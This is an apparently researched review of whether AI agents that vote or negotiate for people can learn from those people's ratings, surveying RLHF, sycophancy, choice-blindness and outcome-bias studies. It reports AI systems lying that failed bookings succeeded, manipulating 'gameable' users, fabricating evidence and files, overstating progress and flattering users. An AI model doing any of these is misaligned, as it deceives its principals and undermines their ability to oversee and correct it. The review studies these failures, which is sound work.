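The study had 200 participants but fewer independent observations, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance and everyone in the same scenario and group read answers from the same small set. One especially misleading answer could therefore affect ten people at once. The differences in utility and regret are large, but they were estimated from only ten scenarios, so their size is uncertain. The study also had no group that used the original, untrained chatbot, so it compares two kinds of training but doesn't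 show how people would have fared without either.

### From advising a shopper to deciding for a principal

A language model supplied all the feedback during training, and the people in the study rated the finished chatbots. To check the model's judgments, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts. Majority votes also hide differences between individuals, which matter most for a personal delegate.

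Such reliance on simulation is common. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on sycophancy and concludes that this research does not evaluate how people perceive the models' responses. The shop experiment is unusually thorough by that standard.

Liang and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but the chatbots they trained were already two to three years old. Larger models might start out more truthful, but they might also find more convincing ways to mislead. The experiment cannot show which would matter more.

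It also tests only one of the two things a delegate has to do. The shopper states her requirement, so the chatbot does not have to work out what she wants and learns from feedback only how to talk about products. A delegate has to learn its principal's preferences from the same ratings that may train it to write misleading reports.

The biggest difference is that the shopper makes the choice herself. She can ask another question, distrust the answer or leave. A delegate has already voted or signed by the time its principal reads the report, so the principal lacks that protection. However, a misleading report cannot change a vote already cast, so it doesn't do the immediate harm that a misleading answer does when it changes what a shopper buys. A delegate could vote well and describe the vote dishonestly. The damage would come later, if training on the ratings led it to prefer votes that are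 easy to praise or gave it a false idea of what the principal wants.

### When only a few users are easy to sway

Some principals will be harder to mislead than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to treat the two groups differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with KTO, a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each output. In each round, simulated users rated conversations with the latest version of the model, and training on those ratings produced the next version. The conversations covered four kinds of task and started from 128,000 different prompts.

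The booking task comes closest to delegation. A user asks the model to book a flight or something similar, and the model tries, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When the model reported the error, users tended to give a thumbs-down. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it tried to talk them out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

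A delegate whose vote failed to register before the deadline would be in a similar situation. If the vote was supposed to appear on a public blockchain, the delegate's principal could discover the lie only by checking the blockchain.

In another task, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The others gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

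Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of missing it. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would strengthen the effects they found. They note that a chatbot normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user, however, reveals a lot about herself in conversation. A delegate has even more information about its principal, because its preference model records what she likes and could also show which explanations she accepts without checking.

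The team tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. One was to add ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapist chatbot remained about as harmful, though its scores on the standard tests improved. The team also used a second language model to remove conversations in which the first had behaved badly. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

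If an agent talks its principal out of a request, she has no failed booking to complain about. Similarly, the non-buyers in the shop study learned nothing new before their second rating. Feedback on outcomes can therefore favour inaction, and a delegate that avoids difficult contracts might get better ratings than a delegate that sometimes signs a bad one.

Asking the model to explain itself was not a reliable check. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapist chatbot a private space to reason in, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained it on such reasoning. They suggest it had absorbed the justifications it gave users, but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

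These experiments show that training can produce bad behaviour when the feedback rewards it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward that behaviour, and they describe one of the other tasks as unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. The experiments also used far more feedback than a small organisation could collect. Even under generous assumptions, House of Stake's members could have produced only about 4,000 ratings. The result therefore applies more directly to a company that trains one model on the ratings of all its customers than to a delegate with a single principal.

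### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had human raters judge two 7-billion-parameter models after training, on tasks with known right answers. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its answers. Raters had three minutes to decide whether to believe each answer. The other model wrote short programs, and raters had ten minutes to test each one.

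Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on the general preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their raters usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

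| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters earned more for correct judgements and spent at least as much time on the trained models, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their errors. On one version of the question task, they were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than tossing a coin. The high error rate before training means that three minutes was barely enough for this task from the start.

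After training, the models' work was harder to check. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code that passed the raters' tests but failed on harder cases. A principal who checks a delegate's work in a hurry is in a similar position to these raters. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

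In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After reviewing the code, they argued that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They call their evidence partial, but think the bugs alone are enough to cast doubt on the original conclusions.

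Unless the bugs also affected the human evaluation, people did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, but it is unclear whether properly conducted RLHF would produce such models. Williams and colleagues had cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way to the simulated users, so the dispute also weakens the case for their simulations. Carroll, who helped lead the simulations, is one of the critics. The shop study is now the better evidence from real people, although its training feedback was simulated.

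### Do human judgements reward agreement?

Training can teach a model to agree with people only if the feedback rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a reward in data that Anthropic had used to train chatbots. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers differed in each of 15,000 pairs that people had compared, using 23 features such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected which answer people chose.

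Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No single feature, including agreement with the user, changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. But Shapira and colleagues showed that training can enlarge even a small preference.

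Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, a chatbot Anthropic released in 2023. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared the model's scores for persuasive answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

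Those workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make their judgements more reliable. A principal who rates her own delegate is judging responses to her own beliefs, so her ratings may be less reliable. The 95% figure also suggests that a delegate should explain why it went against her first impression, because corrections without an explanation did so badly. However, the agreeing answers had an unfair advantage, because the team had selected the most persuasive of 4,096 drafts.

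Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms, such as praising work because the user liked it, increased during reinforcement learning. But using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 drafts made responses less likely to repeat users' mistakes. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

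*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only on general text mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behaviour. When the objection named another answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

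That is a serious weakness in an agent that learns from corrections, because such an agent should yield more readily when it is unsure. The timing rules out general text as the main source of this behaviour, but it doesn't show that ratings caused it, because the later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

### Newer agents that report on their own work

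Later training experiments used other kinds of feedback. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a test with much gentler raters than those of Williams and colleagues. A language model plays an encouraging learner who gives only positive feedback, accepts refusals and never asks for changes, and the system keeps updating the model being tested on her reactions. A principal who thanks her delegate for every vote would give similar feedback, which would reinforce whatever the delegate did, including its mistakes.

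Other recent work tests agents without first training them on ratings. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks in which a tool or file failed. In one case, an agent could not find the dose of a drug, so it picked a number and made up a plausible explanation. In the worst cases, agents fabricated entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names and treated them as the real documents, so the work would have looked successful to the user.

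Pressure can have a similar effect. *DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent that understood a software fault correctly but claimed to have fixed more than it had when it expected to be evaluated. In an aviation safety task, new information called for a different decision, but the original one became more attractive because changing it would have meant a delay and the loss of a reward. *DecepEval* also finds that agents more often leave out limitations or overstate progress than misunderstand the situation. This is most dangerous when the recipient sees only the final report, as a delegate's principal usually does.

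*AgentDecept* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It compares an agent's report with a time-ordered record of what the agent saw and did, and separates misleading reports from honest accounts of failure. It also runs each task with and without added pressure. Developers could test delegates the same way. For example, if an agent reported that it had read the whole budget, they could check that claim against the log of pages it opened.

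A principal's follow-up questions can also cause problems. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models inside software that lets them work in several steps tend to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their answer was wrong. The paper suggests that RLHF causes this, since raters seldom question an answer they like, but could not confirm it without access to the models' internals. It proposes that people make clear whether they are correcting a fact or stating a preference. For the workshop vote, the principal would have to separate "the budget does not pay for software" from "I don't want to fund workshops".

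All four agent papers describe behaviour that would mislead a principal, but none varies the ratings an agent learned from. An agent might invent a file because users rewarded confident answers, because its developers rewarded finished tasks, or because it was imitating text in which people finish what they start. The booking experiment isolates the effect of ratings, but in a much smaller model.

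### From a possible cause to a rate

The experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues can show that training on ratings causes models to please their raters, because the researchers control the feedback. In the shop experiment, both chatbots started from the same model and learned from the same kinds of scenario. The difference in their customers' utility therefore comes from whether the simulated customer saw an outcome before choosing between shops.

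The same control prevents these experiments from showing how often delegates would choose the pleasing decision over the right one in real use. That depends on how often the two differ, which the researchers set themselves when they hid the product features or decided what simulated users would reward. In the earlier 60/80 example, the agent was right and the principal wrong on 32% of proposals, so giving way to her did a lot of damage. If that happened on only 5% of proposals, an equally compliant agent could turn at most that 5% from right decisions into wrong ones.

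*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of real conversations with an AI system. Conversations it classified as having a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Real feedback can therefore favour interactions that may be bad for people, at least in the short term. But users chose what to talk about and whether to rate it, so the comparison cannot show how a model trained on those ratings would behave, or how often a voter's delegate could get better ratings by acting in ways that may be bad for the voter.

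## How well people judge decisions after the fact

Post-decision feedback rests on the assumption that a principal has a preference about a vote and that her rating expresses it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption by secretly changing people's answers and asking them to explain the new ones.

### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu, who later adapted the method to AI training. They often gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness.

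*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice changes to opinions that matter to them, using a paper survey that reversed some of their answers to moral questions after they had written them. People noticed more often than they did with strangers' faces, which most people care little about, and caught between a third and a half of the reversals by Wu's account. But 69% of them missed at least one of two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

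*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result for political opinions. During a close Swedish general election, the researchers asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then altered the answers so that each person appeared to belong to the other camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. Wu cites the study as evidence that false answers can shift how people intend to vote.

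That last finding may not hold everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion must have survived. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's own survey answers made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

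A delegate could create the same situation by accident. Suppose its text profile wrongly records that the principal likes to fund events, and the delegate asks her to confirm this. She might agree and supply a reason, which the delegate would store as further evidence. Her confirmation would probably be more reliable on a subject she felt strongly about, given the higher detection rate for moral opinions.

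### Swapped choices between AI answers

Wu recruited 50 people online for an ordinary RLHF task. Each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. Immediately after four of these choices, Wu showed the participant the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify selecting it. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

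In one case, a participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant then praised the replacement answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". Of the 200 justifications, 42 were similarly based on the replacement answer, 71 were too vague to match to either answer, and 69 described the participant's original choice even though the participant had not reported a swap. Written comments can therefore preserve a preference the person has lost track of, which is a modest argument for asking a principal to explain her star ratings.

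The finding comes from a single-author preprint that relied mostly on language models to classify the justifications. The raters also judged unfamiliar text on subjects that had nothing to do with them. A principal has a stake in how the common fund is spent, and she might notice if someone showed her the wrong vote. But a member who delegated because she had no time to read the proposal is also judging unfamiliar material.

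People missed 91% of the swaps, which suggests that they would seldom catch a recording error and might justify it if asked. The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because in normal use nobody swaps the answers and the developer records the original click. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when tossing a coin would have produced 50%, and this is a better indication of how unstable the clicks are.

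Wu then tested what unreliable labels do to a reward model. He trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on comparisons that Anthropic had published, after swapping a set share of the labels at random. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. For the smaller model, the results were:

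| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the model's favourite changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The useful signal, which Wu measured as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster than the accuracy. For the smaller model, the gap halved when he had swapped about 16% of the labels, and for the larger model when he had swapped about 33%. A developer tracking only accuracy would have seen little wrong at either point.

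The formula that reward models use explains the difference. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The model reproduces this by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 points. If 20% of the labels are then swapped at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls by more than half, to 1.05. A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

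A delegate's preference model needs to capture how strongly its principal prefers one option to another, as well as which one she prefers. If the model underestimates strong preferences, the delegate may interrupt her about cases that were never in doubt, or trade away something she cares about in a negotiation. Its agreement rate could still look normal, because that also measures only whether the delegate chose the option she prefers.

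Errors in close cases do the most damage. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two further ways, first on the pairs with the clearest winner and then on the pairs with the narrowest gap. Swapping the clearest pairs changed which option the smaller model ranked higher in 23% of test pairs. Swapping the closest pairs changed it in 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were random. Principals are presumably also least reliable about close cases.

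Many of the training experiments used language models as stand-ins for human raters. These models may be less likely than people to lose track of what they chose, but more likely to abandon the choice when challenged. Wu had 15 models compare pairs of answers, then calmly and falsely told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But when he acknowledged a model's real choice and told it that the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

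### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The effect of unreliable ratings depends on whether the mistakes point in a consistent direction. The principals in the earlier example favour either grants or thrift. If a fifth of their ratings were reversed at random, because they misremembered the proposal or pressed the wrong button, a principal who favours grants would approve of 68% of plainly reported grant votes instead of 80%, and one who favours thrift would approve of 38% instead of 30%.

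The agent does not account for these slips, so it still classifies anyone who approves of more than about 56% of grant votes as favouring grants. Both principals' approval rates stay on the correct side of that threshold, so the agent will eventually classify them correctly. However, it needs several times as many ratings to reach the same confidence, which is a serious problem for a delegate that receives a few dozen at most.

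The persuasive reports described earlier push thrift-minded principals past that threshold, so collecting more ratings cannot correct the error, even if they come from other readers of such reports.

Wu argues that errors in human feedback are largely consistent errors of this sort. In his view, people form a preference while they answer, and the wording and layout of the question affect it. He swapped labels at random, so the swaps cannot confirm his argument. The experiments on outcomes and on agreement test for consistent errors more directly.

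### Good decisions with bad luck

Suppose a delegate votes to fund a project at a fair price, and the team has finished four of its last five projects. The lead developer then falls ill, and the team delivers nothing. The principal reads about the failure and gives the vote two stars. The vote was sound given what anyone knew at the time, but the delegate's software records that the principal disliked it.

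Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge decisions partly by their outcomes, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, all students, who each rated 15 medical decisions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, who each saw a single case. The case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants learned who had decided to go ahead and whether the operation had succeeded, then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

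| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision and the 8% risk were identical in every version. The outcome's effect on people's judgments was large by the standards of psychology, and much larger than in the original experiment. It also appeared, though less strongly, among the minority who said that outcomes should not count. The average participant thought that people should take the outcome into account.

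The comparison between the two rows matters most for delegation. Failure lowered ratings by 0.86 points when the patient had decided for himself and by 1.36 points when the physician had decided for him. A delegate is in the physician's position, so its principal may blame it more for bad luck than she would blame herself. However, the participants were onlookers, not patients rating their own physicians.

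People also show outcome bias when they judge parents' decisions. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the bias in all four dilemmas it tested, although the size of the effect varied.

A principal can sometimes learn about a decision from its outcome. Readers of the medical case knew the risk, so they could learn nothing about the decision from the result, but a principal often doesn't know what risk her agent took. Suppose a careful agent picks projects that succeed 80% of the time, a careless one picks projects that succeed half the time, and she thinks her agent is equally likely to be either. One failure should lower her estimate that the agent is careful from 50% to 29%. Her two stars would then be a reasonable rating of its competence but weak evidence of whether she likes grants, so software that treats every rating as a statement of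 preference would misinterpret them.

Some of the luck averages out, because the ratings of many similar grants will reflect how often that kind of grant succeeds. But rating by success also introduces a consistent error, because the decision that succeeds most often may not be the most valuable. Suppose two grants cost $10,000 each. The first has a 30% chance of producing software worth $100,000, for an expected gain of $20,000. The second has a 90% chance of producing software worth $15,000, for an expected gain of $3,500. A principal who approves of whatever succeeds will approve of the first kind 30% of the time and the second kind 90%. A delegate trained on her hindsight ratings would learn to avoid ambitious projects, whether or not she wanted it to.

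Waiting for results therefore replaces a bias toward reports that make a good impression with a bias toward luck and caution. The shop study avoided this problem because its outcomes involved no luck. A television either had the required resolution when the customer bought it or did not, so hindsight revealed a fact that the chatbot could have reported. For a delegate, the equivalent fact is what the budget contained on the day of the vote. Whether the developer later fell ill is a matter of luck, and a single star rating mixes that luck with what the delegate could have reported.

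### Do people come to like what was chosen?

Ratings could also be too favorable. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and had them rate everything again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. If a delegate's vote had the same effect, the principal would come to like whatever the delegate had decided, and her approval would be weaker evidence of what she had wanted beforehand. An agent that took her approval at face value would repeat its mistake with the polite principal in the earlier example.

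Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that ratings can move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates two appliances 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise and she really likes one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. She will probably choose the one she likes better. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 5.5 and 4.5, a full point apart in favor of the one she chose, although she likes both as much as before.

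To answer the objection, researchers need to study choices that earlier preferences could not have influenced. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan asked people to choose between holiday destinations that they believed had flashed by too quickly to see. People still rated the destinations higher once they believed they had chosen them. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman also concluded that choosing changes preferences, based on a meta-analysis of only those studies whose designs avoid the statistical problem.

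Choice blindness experiments provide another test, because experimenters swap in an option the person did not choose. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier reports that people come to prefer the swapped-in option. Wu cites similar evidence that swaps in choices between faces carried over into later choices. If choosing only revealed what people already liked, the swapped-in option should have done worse.

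In all of these experiments, though, people thought the choice was their own. Brehm also gave some women an appliance without letting them choose, and their ratings hardly changed. Sharot and her colleagues likewise found no effect when a computer made the choice. A principal knows that her agent cast the vote, so there is little reason to expect her to like the chosen option more because it was chosen. She may judge the agent more kindly because she chose it, but none of these experiments tested that.

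### How people rate answers that agree with them

The agent's agreement with her is a more likely source of kindness. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on how agreement affects ratings and judgement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

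People rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing AI more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Their judgement also shifted in their own favour. In the live conversations, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

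Participants did not seem to recognise the bias. The team's university reports that people described both kinds of AI as objective at the same rate (Stanford University, 2026). Neither the warmth of the reply's tone nor the belief that a human had written it changed the effect on people's judgement. A principal judging whether her delegate's report was fair would therefore be relying on a perception that proved unreliable in these participants.

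The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval but included no neutral reply, so they cannot show whether people rewarded flattery or punished criticism. If people gave higher ratings for each additional compliment, training would push an agent towards ever more flattery. If they merely disliked being contradicted, that push would stop once the agent no longer contradicted them.

Later work points to the second possibility. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

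Two hundred people then discussed political topics with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. Another 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

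The accurate version's instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to the way it contradicted them, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The study therefore implies less about delegates than its title suggests. An agent that explains why it overrode its principal's first impression is likely to get lower ratings, but a more tactful manner might reduce the loss.

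In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate replies, ranging from critical to gushing, to conflicts at work or in private life. Trust and perceived competence rose with mild support and fell again as the replies became sycophantic. An agent that learned from such ratings would settle on polite agreement, which is harder for a principal to spot than gushing praise.

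The effect on people's decisions is less settled than the effect on their ratings. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule using examples. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who received random examples. An agreeable assistant tends to supply examples that fit the person's guess, and these cannot show that the guess is wrong.

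The strongest opposing evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to boost their confidence in their leaning.

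The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. The choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. People also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. The most likely explanation is that the other 38% of the chatbot's considerations included things people had not thought of. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

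The more sycophantic chatbot brought no such benefit on average. It left people's choices about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, which fits the finding that approval peaks at moderate agreement.

These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing AI with a critical one, so they could not tell whether talking to the endorsing AI was worse than talking to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison, but mostly on problems in which people had little pride at stake. A vote on a software budget is more like their tasks than like a quarrel with a friend, but a principal with strong loyalties in her organisation's disputes might react more like someone in a quarrel.

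These studies also tested advice given before a decision. A delegate reports after the decision, so any useful considerations in its report can improve only the principal's rating and her later instructions. Her sense of having understood the matter would also be a poor guide to how much she had learned. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

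## Trials in which AI agents decided for people

A few projects have let AI agents make decisions for people, whereas people in the studies of flattery took advice from a chatbot and decided for themselves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), agents chose between lotteries for people recruited online. The students in *Training AI to Govern for Us* built agents to vote on shareholder proposals. Event Horizon, a developer of voting software, has deployed personal voting agents in blockchain organisations.

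A trial can test whether ratings can teach an agent to represent someone only if it records the person's rating of a decision, separately measures whether the decision was right for them, and lets the ratings change the agent. Each project meets some of these requirements.

| | What the agents decided | What people judged | Independent check | Did the judgements change the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
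| Anthropic's market | Sales of belongings | Fairness, satisfaction and a ranking of four outcomes | Prices and number of deals | No |
| Ellis and Huang | Choices between lotteries | Which of two agents to trust, before seeing its choices | The person's own choices | No |
| Stanford class | Votes on ten shareholder proposals | Nothing systematic | The student's own earlier votes | No |
| Event Horizon | Votes in blockchain organisations | The agent's votes, by chatting with it | None reported | Yes, through the agent's notes |

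The only project that let people's reactions change their agents is also the only one that reports no independent check.

### A market run by agents

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became their agent's instructions. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

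The company ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants saw their results from all four runs and judged them before they learned which run was real or how the runs differed. The real run used only Opus agents, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

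People with an agent running Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer got a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average person made about 5.4 deals in the real run, so losing $2.50 on each would have cost them about $14. Anthropic cautions that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

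People's judgements barely reflected the difference. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 in the middle, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a gap that chance could easily produce. Twenty-eight of the people who ranked the runs had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Seventeen of them ranked the Opus run higher, and 11 the Haiku run.

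Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is limited. Only 28 people were compared, and they split 17 to 11 in favor of Opus, the stronger agent. That split is compatible with a true preference for Opus of about 42% to 76%, so most people may have liked its results better. The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other". If its ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent's good sales and good purchases would have moved the average in opposite directions and cancelled out.

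Prices are a check that the ratings could not influence, but they capture only part of what people wanted, so preferring the Haiku run was not necessarily a mistake. People were ranking whole bundles of things bought and sold, and a person may care more about getting a bike at all than about paying $10 less for it. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, and a lower price would not have made it useful. Another participant, Mark, had told the interviewer that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". An agent that bargained with them for every dollar would have represented him badly.

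If the company had let each of those 28 people keep the agent whose run they ranked higher, 11 would have kept the weaker negotiator. They could compare four outcomes side by side, so they were better placed to judge than most principals, who would see only the contract their delegate signed.

Telling the agent to bargain harder made little difference either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as a cowboy down on his luck because its owner had asked it to. A principal who tells her delegate to "be tougher" might therefore get tougher messages but the same prices, and rate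 the delegate higher because of the messages.

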